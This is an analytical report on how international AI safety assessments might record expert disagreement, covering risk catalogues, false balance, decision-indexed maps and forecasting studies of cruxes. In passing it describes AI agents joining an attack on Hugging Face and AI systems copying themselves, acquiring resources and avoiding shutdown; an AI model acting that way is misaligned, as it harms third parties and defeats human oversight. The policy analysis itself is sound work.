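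The repository supports the argument that short lists leave out risks. When the team first published it, even the most thorough framework lacked about 30% of the risks found across all of them, according to MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, CSAIL. Slattery and colleagues found that only 7% of frameworks covered the risks of many AI systems interacting, and only 3% covered the welfare of AI systems themselves. The risks of interacting systems seem less exotic since July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Somebody who relied on one popular framework before then would probably not have read about the problem.

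However, the repository lists risks, not disagreements about them. An entry shows that a framework included a danger, but not how likely the framework considered it or which experts dismiss it. The project's own staff seem to recognise this limit. In a guidance file for AI assistants, the MIT AI Risk Initiative sends questions about which risks exist to the repository, and questions about which risks matter most to a separate survey of experts.

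A catalogue can also cover values. The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), which assesses research on nature for governments much as the IPCC does on climate, published an assessment of the diverse values of nature in 2022. The assessment reviewed more than 50 methods of valuing nature and described four broad ways in which people relate to it: living from it, with it, in it and as part of it. If a government wants to dam a river, an engineer may value the electricity, an ecologist may value the habitat for its own sake, and a community upstream may regard the river as kin. More data on the flow of water won't settle that dispute, and an assessment that reported only the engineer's values would have favoured one side without disclosing it. The IPBES assessment also went beyond description and concluded that governments and markets had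 relied on too narrow a set of values, a conclusion that some of the people whose values it described would reject.

### One adviser's dissent in 2024

The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), published eight months before the first full edition of the International AI Safety Report, included a page headed "Differing views" for advisers who still disagreed with the text. Both entries are from Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland, one of the 32 members of the Expert Advisory Panel.

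In his first entry, Seoighe objected that the report's general tone was too negative. He worried that the language might suggest a bleak future for humanity whatever anyone did, and that policymakers would therefore take the report less seriously. In the second, he asked for future editions to assess the effects of generative AI on information, education and democracy, and the regulatory approaches that might reduce the risks. He also wanted them to discuss human rights assessments done before AI systems are developed and deployed, and called their absence from the report a significant omission.

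Neither entry disputes a finding or an estimate. No minister would choose differently after learning whether the tone was too negative, so a report strictly limited to decisive disagreements would leave both out. Both are still worth recording. The 2026 edition dropped bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, which the 2025 edition covered. A government that regrets the change can point out that a member of the advisory panel had asked for broader coverage two years earlier. The 2026 table of contents lists no page of differing views.

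The page still shows little about how far the panel agreed. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* page describes the interim report as deliberately inclusive of different views, and the main text mentions that experts disagree about the pace of progress and the risk of losing control of AI. But 31 of the 32 advisers have no entry under "Differing views". They may have been content with the text, or they may have had objections they didn't think worth a public note. Finding out how far they agreed would require asking every member a direct question and printing the answers.

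### Length and readability

The 2025 edition of the Safety Report had 298 pages, according to Global Relay. The 2026 edition has a narrower scope, but its list of references still begins only on page 157. Giving one page to every risk in the MIT repository would have made its main text about eleven times as long. Bengio wrote in 2024 that the interim report had been too rushed to treat every issue in the depth it deserved, and that later editions would have to balance breadth against depth.

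Supporters of cataloguing reply that a full record, like a dictionary, doesn't have to be read from cover to cover. An assessment could have a short summary for ministers and a searchable record for everyone else. This would serve researchers and specialist officials well, but ministers less well, because the sea-level case shows how much can be lost between the record and the summary. Someone has to decide which recorded disputes go into the summary, and they need some test of importance to do it.

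Even the summaries of international assessments can be hard to read. Barkemeyer, Dessai and colleagues (2016), in *Linguistic analysis of IPCC summaries for policymakers and associated coverage*, scored the IPCC's summaries from 1990 to 2014 with the Flesch Reading Ease formula, which gives lower scores to texts with longer sentences and more complex words. The summaries averaged 20, whereas tabloid articles about them averaged 50. The 2014 summary on reducing emissions scored lowest, at 6.7.

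Katharine Mach and colleagues judged the summaries less harshly, finding their reading level comparable to that of reference texts, according to *Climate summaries 'for grownups,' but not too difficult for policymakers* (2016). Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?* compares the final versions to a World Bank report and adds that accessibility mostly improved during revision. Barkemeyer and colleagues looked only at the last stage, when governments approve a summary line by line, and found that the text became harder to read in five of eight cases.

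Those five were the sessions with the most political tension. In the three sessions where delegates cooperated well, the text became easier to read. Barkemeyer and colleagues suggest that a greater need to compromise may produce longer and more complex sentences, though eight sessions are too few to prove it. If two camps don't have to agree on a sentence, the writers can give each camp its own short sentence, and both may be clearer than the compromise. Nobody seems to have tested whether officials find a list of plain, conflicting statements easier to use than one tangled paragraph. Flesch scores wouldn't show this, because they measure only the length of sentences and words. A report that described forty disputes in short, clear sentences would score well and could still leave an official with no idea which one to raise with her minister.

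### False balance

*False balance* means giving a weak view the same prominence as a strong one, so that readers think experts are evenly divided when they are not. A catalogue of views is prone to it because it is natural to give each one a paragraph.

If 38 of the 40 experts instead put the probability of an accident at 1% and only two put it at 20%, the average is 1.95%, so a government with a threshold of 5% should not adopt the rule. But an official who reads one paragraph for each view may treat them as equally credible, settle on the midpoint of 10.5%, and recommend the rule.

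| Experts who say 1% | Experts who say 20% | What all 40 can sign | Average over experts | Midpoint of the two views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | at least 1% | 5.75% | 10.5% |
| 38 | 2 | at least 1% | 1.95% | 10.5% |

The agreed statement and the midpoint are the same in both rows. With a threshold of 5%, the agreed statement may mislead the government in the first row, and the midpoint will mislead it in the second. The government needs to know how many experts hold each view.

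A cataloguer would therefore print how many experts hold each view and why. The form that the UN panel used for election interference, "Some experts believe X, while others contest it", would not be enough. Giving both the numbers and the reasons works well if the experts are about equally competent and have thought about the question separately. It works less well if 30 of them are repeating one influential paper, or if the two in the minority are the only ones who have studied the subject. In 2007 a port would have learned less about rapid ice loss from a headcount of all climate scientists than from the opinions of a few dozen glaciologists. So the writers would also have to describe how strong the evidence is, and two camps that disagree about the probability will often disagree about that too.

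### Disagreement as a reason for delay

Governments that would rather not act and companies that oppose a rule can quote any unresolved dispute as a reason to wait. In a speech in November 2009, shortly before the Copenhagen climate summit, the Australian prime minister Kevin Rudd complained that some politicians were presenting a scientific consensus as "little more than an unfolding debate". A catalogue of AI disagreements would give such people a great deal to quote on every subject, with the authority of an international body behind it.

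Supporters of recording the full range of views think that hiding dissent does not protect an assessment from its critics. Hulme observes that many critics of the IPCC share with its defenders the belief that properly conducted science leads to unanimity. To anyone who believes this, a single dissenting scientist is enough to discredit the consensus, and such a scientist is easy to find. If the assessment has already printed the dissenting view, how many people hold it, and how others respond to it, the critic has nothing new to reveal. The argument is sensible, but Hulme offers no case in which printing a dissent undermined a campaign to delay action.

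A better defence is that disagreement alone doesn't justify waiting. If a rule is worth adopting whether the figure is 20% or 60%, a dispute between the two is no reason to delay it. But to say so alongside the dispute, the report's writers would need to know what the rule costs and what it would prevent. They would then be doing what supporters of crux-focused reporting want, while keeping the other disputes in the report.

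### A catalogue also selects

Nobody can record every view, so the writers have to decide which ones are serious. Before its sixth assessment, the IPCC asked chapter teams to seek the "full range of views" but, as Hulme notes, did not define exactly what that meant or how to do it. In AI, the writers would have to decide whether a view counts if only one professor holds it, or if no professor does but the engineers who build the systems do.

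Slattery and colleagues had to settle questions like these with fixed rules when they built the MIT repository. They stopped screening once their tool estimated that few relevant records remained, which left 9,343 of the 17,288 records unscreened. They excluded documents about a single category of risk because they were collecting frameworks, so a book about AI and biological weapons would not have qualified. They accepted preprints and reports as well as journal articles. If they had required peer-reviewed articles, an accepted rule in most sciences, they would have kept 25 of their 74 documents.

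The writers also have to decide how finely to divide the views. Slattery and colleagues point out that "privacy" can refer to a model leaking personal data from its training material or to freedom from government surveillance. A catalogue with one entry for privacy would hide a difference that matters to almost any regulator. Dividing further can also mislead. Suppose a report has one entry for everyone who expects AI progress to continue, but five for the doubters, according to whether they expect a shortage of data, electricity, money, chips or new ideas. An official who counts the entries may conclude that most experts expect a slowdown, even though every entry is accurate and the writers left nobody out.

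The choices made in compiling a catalogue are arguably easier to inspect than a judgment about which disputes would change a government's decision. Slattery and colleagues published their search results, their reasons for exclusion and their database, so anyone who disagrees with their choices can make different ones. An assessment of expert opinion could also publish its rules for admitting and grouping views. Its writers would still have to settle those rules before they started, and a government whose experts' views were excluded would have much the same complaint as one whose decision was not covered by a list of decisive disagreements.

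## The case for sorting disagreements by decision and by value

Supporters of a conditional map think both complaints are fair and that one document can answer them. The assessors would keep the full record of serious views and index it by decision and by set of values. In their report on the old house, the two surveyors would index the crack under "whether to buy" and the date of the kitchen under "whether to protect the building". A couple who loved the house enough to pay for underpinning could see that, for them, the crack affects only the price they should offer.

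### Where the idea comes from

The most developed version of this case comes from climate policy. Ottmar Edenhofer co-chaired the IPCC working group that assesses ways of reducing emissions, a subject on which almost any statement helps somebody's preferred policy. *Cartography of pathways* (Edenhofer and Kowarsch, 2015) argues that nobody can judge a goal properly before seeing what the means of reaching it would do. It therefore objects to the common view that politicians should set the goals and experts should only find the means. Another common view is that experts should work out the best policy and recommend it, but this often means hiding disputed value judgments behind a claim of consensus.

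Their example is a hypothetical government that wants to limit global warming to 2°C as cheaply as possible. It taxes carbon and subsidises renewable energy, and energy companies respond by burning large amounts of plant material, which looks like the cheapest way to reach the target. But producing that much plant material changes how people use land, which can release more greenhouse gases, and it may raise food prices. The government had not listed affordable food among its goals, because it hadn't expected a climate policy to affect it. It now has to add that goal, and it may even reconsider the 2°C limit.

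An assessment on this model has three stages. Experts and the people affected first define the problem together, and if they can't agree on a definition, they explore the rival ones. The experts then describe several routes, each with its own goals and means, and trace the consequences of each, including side effects. They leave the choice of route to public debate and to politicians. Once a government has acted, the experts study what happened and use it in the next assessment.

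The experts don't have to agree on which route is best, only that their account of each one is sound. This could help a body like the UN panel. Forty members who disagree about whether AI is putting young people out of work may still agree on what that would mean for a retraining programme if it were true. Edenhofer and Kowarsch also expect a political benefit, because a minister given several workable routes can't claim that the science supports only one.

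The IPCC has partly worked this way. In 2014 Edenhofer's working group explored what different levels of ambition would involve, without recommending a limit on warming. Edenhofer and Kowarsch wanted later reports to compare more systematically how the world would look after 1.5°C, 2°C or 3.5°C of warming.

Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist, had made a related proposal in *The Honest Broker* (2007). He defines an honest broker as an expert who expands, or at least clarifies, the range of options so that others can choose according to their own values. If a visitor asks where to eat, an advocate names one restaurant, while an honest broker hands over a guide to all of them. Edenhofer and Kowarsch think advisers should go further and help people reconsider what they want. For example, a visitor who asks for the cheapest meal in town may change his mind when he learns that it is an hour's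 walk away.

In *Keep it complex*, a 2010 article in *Nature*, Andy Stirling, who studies science policy at the University of Sussex, argued that governments press advisers for a single answer even when the evidence can't support one. He distinguished cases in which experts know the possible outcomes but not their probabilities from cases in which they disagree about which outcomes matter or how to describe them. Better estimates of probability help in the first kind of case but do little in the second. Stirling wanted advice to be *plural and conditional*, meaning that advisers should set out several reasonable interpretations and state the assumptions and values each depends on.

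*Robust decision making* is a way to find those conditions. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, developed it for decisions on which people can't agree about the probabilities. Analysts start with a policy rather than a forecast. They run the policy through a computer model hundreds or thousands of times, with a different combination of assumptions each time, and mark the runs in which it fails. A statistical search then finds the assumptions those runs have in common. A city might learn that its water plan fails mainly when rainfall drops by more than a tenth and the population grows by more than a quarter. The council would then know to focus its debate on those two forecasts, even if nobody could say how likely the combination was. CFG's researchers similarly looked for policies that would work on all five of their AI paths, but an official also needs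 to know the conditions under which each policy would fail.

### A specimen entry on AI and employment

Both international assessments record a dispute about AI and jobs. Bengio and colleagues report that some economists expect modest effects and little change in total employment, while others argue that wages and employment could fall significantly if AI surpasses people at nearly all tasks. They attribute the disagreement partly to different assumptions about whether AI will eventually do nearly all work more cheaply than people, and whether new kinds of work will appear. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites a large survey of forecasts in which most of the disagreement remained when experts considered the same scenario of AI progress. These experts disagreed mainly about how labour markets would absorb AI.

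The UN panel presents two findings together about AI's current effects on work. Young American workers in occupations exposed to AI have fared worse, while Danish studies show almost no effect on hours, wages or hiring. Most readers would assume that the studies contradict each other. Anyone writing an entry for a map of disagreements would have to check whether they do, because the entry must specify what the disagreement is about.

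The American study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses payroll records for 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. In the August 2026 edition, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations fell by about 11% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. In the other three-fifths it rose by about 10%. The exposed occupations therefore employed 19% fewer young people than if they had kept pace with the rest (89 instead of 110 for every 100 employed in November 2022). The same measure gave 15% a year earlier. (Earlier editions led with figures of 13% and 16%, but those were adjusted for shocks to individual firms, so they aren't comparable with the 19%.) The gap comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, not from dismissals, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of job losses across the whole economy.

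Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and the gap is larger in their sample than in national surveys. Economists at Google blamed interest rates, according to Fortune (2026). Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening long after rates peaked, and that it is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to replace human tasks rather than assist with them.

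Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations and linked their answers to official records up to December 2024. They compared chatbot users with similar non-users and could rule out an average effect on earnings or hours larger than 2%. The 2025 version, which the UN panel cites, put the limit at 1% (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025, abstract). They also found the American pattern of falling early-career employment in exposed occupations, but no link between it and firms' use of chatbots. Workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots changed their hiring of young people no differently from workplaces that didn't.

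The two studies therefore agree that young people in exposed occupations have lost ground, but disagree about why. Even that disagreement may be narrower than it looks, because the Danish records end eighteen months before the American ones, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't can miss some effects. For example, a firm without a chatbot may hire fewer juniors because it expects to buy one soon, or because it is losing customers to a rival that already has one.

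An official needs answers to four questions that the UN panel's comparison combines: how large the gap is, how much of it AI caused, whether the losses will spread to other workers, and whether retraining helps. Bengio and colleagues report that studies of retraining show mixed results.

Suppose a government is considering two measures. It could spend 100 million euros on retraining young people who can't find a first job in an exposed occupation. It could also make large employers phase in, over several years, any AI system that replaces entry-level staff. Bengio and colleagues list the pacing of deployment among the measures researchers have proposed. The phase-in would cost the economy 400 million euros in lost output.

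If AI caused the gap, the old jobs won't return, and retraining that works would add 160 million euros to the trainees' later earnings. If high interest rates caused it, many trainees would find such jobs without retraining once rates fell, so the gain would be only 60 million. Retraining that doesn't work would add 20 million in either case. The phase-in would preserve 300 million euros of young people's earnings if AI caused the gap, and another 600 million if AI is about to displace other workers too. These figures are invented, but a real entry would need estimates of the same kind.

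The government's values matter because some people gain while others pay. One government might count every euro equally, while another might count a euro twice when it goes to a worker who would otherwise be unemployed.

| Measure and circumstances | Cost | Gain if every euro counts equally | Gain if displaced workers' euros count double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining works, AI caused the gap | 100 | 160 | 320 |
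| Retraining works, interest rates caused the gap | 100 | 60 | 120 |
| Retraining doesn't work | 100 | 20 | 40 |
| Phase-in, AI did not cause the gap, losses don't spread | 400 | 0 | 0 |
| Phase-in, AI caused the gap, losses don't spread | 400 | 300 | 600 |
| Phase-in, AI did not cause the gap, losses spread | 400 | 600 | 1,200 |
| Phase-in, AI caused the gap, losses spread | 400 | 900 | 1,800 |

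A government should adopt a measure when the gain exceeds the cost, which gives the following index:

| Decision | Every euro counts equally | Displaced workers' euros count double |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to fund retraining | Did AI cause the gap, and does retraining work? Fund it only if both answers are yes. | Does retraining work? The cause of the gap makes no difference. |
| Whether to require a phase-in | Will the losses spread? The cause of the gap makes no difference. | Did AI cause the gap, or will the losses spread? Either is enough. |

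Economists argue mostly about the cause of the gap, and that dispute matters in two of the four cells. A government that counts every euro equally needs to follow it when deciding about retraining, but not when deciding about the phase-in. A government that gives displaced workers priority needs to follow it only when deciding about the phase-in. A simple list of decisive disagreements would have to include the dispute for all governments or for none.

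AI may also have caused only part of the gap. With these figures, a government that counts every euro equally should fund effective retraining if AI caused more than 40% of the gap. A government that counts displaced workers' euros double, and doesn't expect the losses to spread, should require the phase-in only if AI caused more than two-thirds of it. If researchers established that AI caused about half, the first government should fund the retraining, but the second should not require the phase-in. Even if AI had caused all of the gap, the phase-in would cost more than it gained if the true gap were more than a third smaller than the payroll records suggest. Lempert and colleagues' method searches for conditions like these, although with so few variables you can work them out by hand.

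Edenhofer and Kowarsch would then want the government to reconsider its goals. Humlum and Vestergaard found that chatbot users were more likely than other workers to have changed occupation. Many had moved into IT support or office work, which don't require formal qualifications, and the earnings of those who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers. These people are still too few to affect average earnings, and chatbots may not be the reason they moved. But if chatbots are the reason, a phase-in rule that kept AI out of workplaces would protect some young workers and hold others back. A government that set out to protect entry-level jobs might decide it cares more about routes into better ones, and would then need a different column in the index.

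### The number of entries

The specimen deals with one dispute, two decisions and two sets of values. The UN panel listed seven evidence gaps. If each gap breaks down into four questions, as the specimen's dispute did, and the map covers ten decisions and three sets of values, there are 7 × 4 × 10 × 3 = 840 cells to consider. At five cells to a page, they would fill 168 pages, slightly more than the main text of the 2026 Safety Report. The questions also affect one another. For example, retraining is worth less if AI is about to displace people from the occupations they are retraining for, and the specimen ignores this.

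The mapping is poorly suited to a panel that has to publish every year. Edenhofer and Kowarsch themselves called it "an immense and time-consuming effort". They expected it to need preliminary studies, academic rewards for the people who do them, and cooperation between disciplines that rarely work together. They also noted that governments may not want experts to examine their policies.

But most of the 840 cells would be empty. A dispute about chemical weapons doesn't affect decisions about retraining, so the authors can quickly dismiss every cell that combines the two. If each of the 28 questions affects only two of the ten decisions, 168 cells remain, which would fill about 34 pages.

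The assessment also doesn't need a separate column for each set of values, because small differences in values often leave the answer unchanged. It could instead give the weight at which the answer changes. In the specimen, a government that gives a displaced worker's euro a weight above about 1.67 should fund any retraining that works, whatever caused the gap. If the losses don't spread, the cause starts to matter for the phase-in once that weight passes about 1.33. An official whose minister would set the weight at 1.5 can see that she needs to know the cause for both decisions, which neither column of the table would have shown her. Using one entry for each pair of question and decision reduces the map to 56 entries.

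Some values can't be expressed as weights on such a scale. A government might believe that a society owes every young person a fair chance of a first job, and that cheaper services for everybody else can't make up for withholding it. The map would have to describe this view and its implications in words. In judging the phase-in, such a government would care much less about the lost output than about whether the rule would protect any jobs, which again depends on the cause of the gap and on whether the losses will spread. Stirling's idea of plural advice calls for entries like this, though they take longer to write and are harder to check.

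The authors would still choose the rows and columns. There may be no neutral way to do this, and somebody has to authorise the choice on behalf of many governments. Edenhofer and Kowarsch see the danger of bias and want policymakers and other affected people to help choose. If the authors publish their reasoning, a government can correct some of the choices itself. For example, a finance ministry that thinks the phase-in would cost 250 million euros instead of 400 million can replace the figure and find that the cause of the gap now matters even if every euro counts equally. It can't do the same for a decision the authors never considered, although the full record might give it the material to write its own entry.

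### Publishing the map in layers

Even 56 entries are too many for an official to read in one afternoon, but supporters of a map can reply that she doesn't need to read them all. A layered report would open with a page for each decision, followed by the entries and their calculations, and then the full record of expert views. An official advising on retraining would read the page on retraining and go further only if her minister questioned something.

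Assessments already come in layers. The 2026 Safety Report has an executive summary, a box of key information at the head of each section, and the sections themselves. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI plans to supplement its annual report with briefs on particular themes, possibly including the environment and child safety. But these layers are organised by subject rather than by decision. An official considering the phase-in would find the employment studies in the Safety Report's section on labour markets, and much of the evidence on whether AI will soon be able to do other people's jobs in a section on capabilities some fifty pages earlier. A page organised around the phase-in would put them together.

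Layers also make a map easier to keep up to date. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen plan to update the main results of *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) every month. The map's writers could add each new figure to the bottom layer as it arrived, and rewrite the page on retraining only when the evidence had shifted enough to change the choice.

Important points can get lost when a report is condensed, as the caveats about the ice sheets were in 2007. A map could guard against this by requiring each decision's page to include every question whose answer would change the choice under any of the values covered. In the specimen, the retraining page would have two questions and the phase-in page would have three, including the size of the gap. The rule would also have put rapid ice loss on a page about sea walls, even if the writers had no model they trusted.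 The port would still have had to decide how seriously to take that possibility without an estimate of its probability.

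## Whether decisive disagreements can be identified reliably

Anyone who wants to report only decisive disagreements, or to index disputes by the decisions they affect, has to say which answers would change a government's choice before those answers are known. Surveyors can tell a couple buying an old house that a crack matters before anyone digs up the foundations, because they have seen plenty of subsidence and know what each possible finding would mean for the purchase. Writers of AI assessments need the same kind of knowledge, often about systems that nobody has built.

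Researchers have looked for cruxes by questioning experts, surveying them and analysing their public statements. As with double crux, the researchers nearly always studied beliefs, so their results are only indirect evidence about governments' decisions.

### Asking both sides what would change their minds

In 2022 a forecasting tournament brought together specialists and *superforecasters* (people with an outstanding record of predicting world events) to discuss threats to humanity. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. They had four months and an incentive to share their best arguments, but neither group changed the other's views much (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, 2025).

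A follow-up project tried to find out why. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people who were concerned about AI. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, the participants read, argued online and met in pairs on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (extinction or an unrecoverable collapse) by 2100. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

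The participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The researchers turned the most promising into forecasting questions, nearly all of which would have an answer by 2030. Each participant estimated how likely the answer was to be yes, and how likely a catastrophe would be if it was. The strongest question was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can work out how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down in the outside world.

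Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the effect with a typical pair, called Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, puts the risk at 0.2%, and Yael puts it at 22.9%. After a "yes", Yael would go up to 30.5% and Blake would hardly move, widening the gap. After a "no", Yael would come down to 19.4%. Between them they give a "yes" a chance of about 22%. On average, the answer would narrow the gap by about one percentage point, or roughly 5% of it. Most of that would come from concerned people lowering their estimates if nothing happens, which they can't do until the end of 2030.

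The concerned participants' best questions were mostly about *alignment*, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, while the sceptics wanted to know about lethal technologies and AI systems seeking power. The top question for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds, which is of little use to an assessment because it leaves open what would change them. Six questions, including whether the US government would require AI systems to be tested before release, made no difference to the median member of either group.

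The researchers had hoped for a better result. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* that when people disagree this much, probably no single question could bring them much closer, because if one could, they would already disagree less.

### A small shift can change a decision

The 5% figure measures how much nearer to each other the two sides would get. A government needs to know something else, which is whether the answer would carry the risk across its threshold for acting. The medians for the METR question are:

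| Group | Risk if testers find the abilities | Risk if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 1% | 0.1% |
| Concerned | 25% | 22.8% |

Suppose a safety measure has a threshold of 0.5%. A government that trusts the sceptics should adopt it after a "yes" but not after a "no", so the METR question is a crux for that government, even though the answer would leave about 95% of the experts' disagreement in place. A government that trusts the concerned group should adopt the measure either way. (The first government shouldn't pay much to learn the answer early, because the median sceptic gives a "yes" only a 1% chance.)

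The project also included a wide disagreement that may not affect the choice of policy. One sceptic thought that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity warranted the same policy as a 25% chance, because both were far too high.

Two AI forecasts provide a public example. The scenario *AI 2027* describes AI systems that automate AI research and overtake people at almost everything within a few years. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, expects AI to change society over decades, as electricity did. Few well-known forecasts are further apart, yet in late 2025 authors from both sides published a joint statement in the magazine *Asterisk* listing what they agreed on. They wanted more transparency, auditing and reporting from AI companies, and governments with enough expertise to follow the industry. They also agreed that people shouldn't hand control of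 critical systems to AI.

A government deciding whether to require reports from AI companies has some reason to think that its decision doesn't depend on the dispute over timelines. It can learn this by asking both sides what they would do, without waiting to see whose forecast is right. That is probably the most reliable way to show that a dispute isn't decisive. But the authors were looking for common ground, so they left out measures on which they differ. They may also disagree about the details, since someone who expects superhuman AI within three years might want weekly reports, while someone who expects it in thirty might be content with annual ones. And a handful of authors can't speak for experts who oppose any new rules.

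### How stable the answers are

Rosenberg and colleagues asked the METR question twice, with slightly different wording. The concerned group's median estimate of the risk after a "no" was 12% the first time, when participants spent about ten minutes on the question, and 22.8% the second time, when they spent about an hour. The researchers calculated both figures from participants' other answers rather than asking for them directly, and medians in a group of 11 are unstable. But the first figure suggests that a "no" would reassure this group a great deal, and the second that it would hardly matter. An assessor who relied on the quick version would have overestimated the question's importance.

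The wording also causes problems. One sceptic pointed out that models might have all three abilities "but only barely", and that this would not lead to disaster. A participant who thinks AI is dangerous will tend to imagine an alarming "yes", while one who doesn't will tend to imagine a "yes" that is only technically true. Both could then see the same result in 2030 and conclude that it was about what they had expected.

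Some questions are much more informative than others, however, and experts can help to find them. In *Conditional Trees* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts to draw simplified networks of events that might lead to a disaster, with a probability for each link. The researchers then turned the important links into forecasting questions. According to Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a page that invites the public to forecast on the same questions, the study involved 21 experts and ran from May 2022 to October 2023, and the disaster was AI reducing the human population to below 5,000 before 2100. Eight superforecasters estimated how much each answer would change their view of the risk. On average, the new questions that would have an answer by 2030 were nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites.

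That is a good argument against choosing disputes by how much attention they get. But popularity is a weak standard of comparison, and a question nine times as informative as a nearly useless one may still not be worth much. The score also measures how far eight people said they would change their views, and nobody has yet observed whether they do.

Both studies collected their forecasts in 2022 and 2023, and some AI progress has since come sooner than the forecasters expected. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected an AI system to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the specialists expected it in 2030. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached that standard in July 2025, so both forecasts were too late, the superforecasters' by about twice as much. By the sceptics' own account, though, this shouldn't have affected their view of the danger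 much, because a question about AI solving new mathematical problems had no value for the median sceptic in 2023. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 comes closer to what the sceptics said would worry them, but it doesn't settle the METR question, which requires a group of testers to conclude that models have all three of the abilities it specifies.

Experts may also sometimes be right not to give a single figure. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, compares AI risk to a six-sided die. One face has a star, two don't, and the other three are hidden, so the chance of rolling a star is at least 1/6 but could be as high as 4/6. If you should take a precaution whenever the chance is above 1/10, you should take it whatever is on the hidden faces, and a dispute about them is not a crux. If the threshold is 1/2, the hidden faces decide the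 matter, but you can't calculate the value of seeing them without assuming something about what they show. The crux test therefore still works when every plausible figure is on the same side of the threshold. When the figures are on both sides, the test can still identify a crux, but it can't be used to measure how much that dispute matters compared with others.

### Surveys, podcasts and rankings

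Intensive projects with 22 people are slow, so an assessment might prefer to send experts a questionnaire. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 AI experts and got answers from 111, most of them academics. Only 10% responded, so the results may not represent AI experts as a whole. The answers fell into two clusters. People who thought of AI as a tool also tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that we can switch off a system that misbehaves. The others expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves.

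Many respondents were unfamiliar with ideas they would need to name their own cruxes. *Instrumental convergence*, the theory that advanced AI systems would tend to seek resources and avoid being shut down whatever their final goals, is behind much of the concern about losing control of AI. In Field's sample, 63% had at most heard of it. They can't say whether evidence for the theory would change their minds, at least until someone explains it to them.

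Field's results also suggest that inferring policy views from views about risk can be unreliable. Of the respondents, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated, and 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about them. At least a fifth therefore agreed with both statements.

*Why They Disagree* tries to identify disagreements without questioning experts. In its latest version, from September 2026, several language models break down what guests said on the Lex Fridman podcast into conclusions and premises. They then compare optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones and look for where the arguments diverge. The method separates root divergences from derivative ones, which would disappear if the root were resolved. An assessment could use this to cut a list of ten disputes to the two or three that generate the rest.

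For example, the study compares Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with the investor Ray Dalio. Both think AI will eliminate jobs. They disagree about whether a few people will get most of the gains, whether the labour market will recover without government help, and two questions of value. Whether the market will recover is relevant to a decision about retraining, but a report that listed the two men as an optimist and a pessimist about jobs would have omitted that disagreement.

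The method also finds that people who sound opposed often don't contradict each other. Of 2,358 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about employment, only 37% were incompatible, compared with 82% for existential risk. But 76% of all the conclusions depended on at least one unstated premise that the models supplied. Two people checked the results for thirty speakers. The study covers what guests said in public, which may not be why they hold their views. It can suggest candidates for the list of cruxes, but it doesn't test any of the divergences against a decision, so somebody still has to work out what a government would do differently.

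The Delphi study of 272 experts is closer to governments' concerns because it asked about specific harms over the next five years. In three rounds in late 2025, the experts rated 24 risks from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Assuming that organisations and governments carry on as now, the experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe. The average for AI systems with dangerous capabilities was 21.5%. When the experts assumed that "pragmatic mitigations" were in place, five risks stayed above 10%.

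*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* gives some idea of how much difference mitigation as a whole might make, but not of whether any particular measure works. Its averages can also hide a decisive disagreement. The panel's average would have been 21.5% whether everyone had said 21.5% or half had said 1% and half 42%. With a threshold of 5%, only the second case contains a decisive disagreement.

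### Disputes that matter only together

So far, each dispute has been judged separately, which can lead to serious errors when a danger requires two things to happen. Suppose an AI accident occurs only if a model has a certain ability and its developer's safeguards then fail. Experts disagree about each probability, with some estimating 0.1 and others 0.4. The government is considering the same safety rule as before, with a threshold of 0.05.

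| Model has the ability | Safeguards then fail | Risk of an accident | Adopt the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | No |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.04 | No |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.04 | No |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.16 | Yes |

An assessor who starts with the two low figures and tests one dispute at a time will raise the first probability to 0.4 and get a risk of 0.04. The government still shouldn't adopt the rule at that risk, so the assessor will drop the first dispute, and then the second for the same reason. The report will therefore omit both disputes, although using both high figures would raise the risk to more than three times the threshold.

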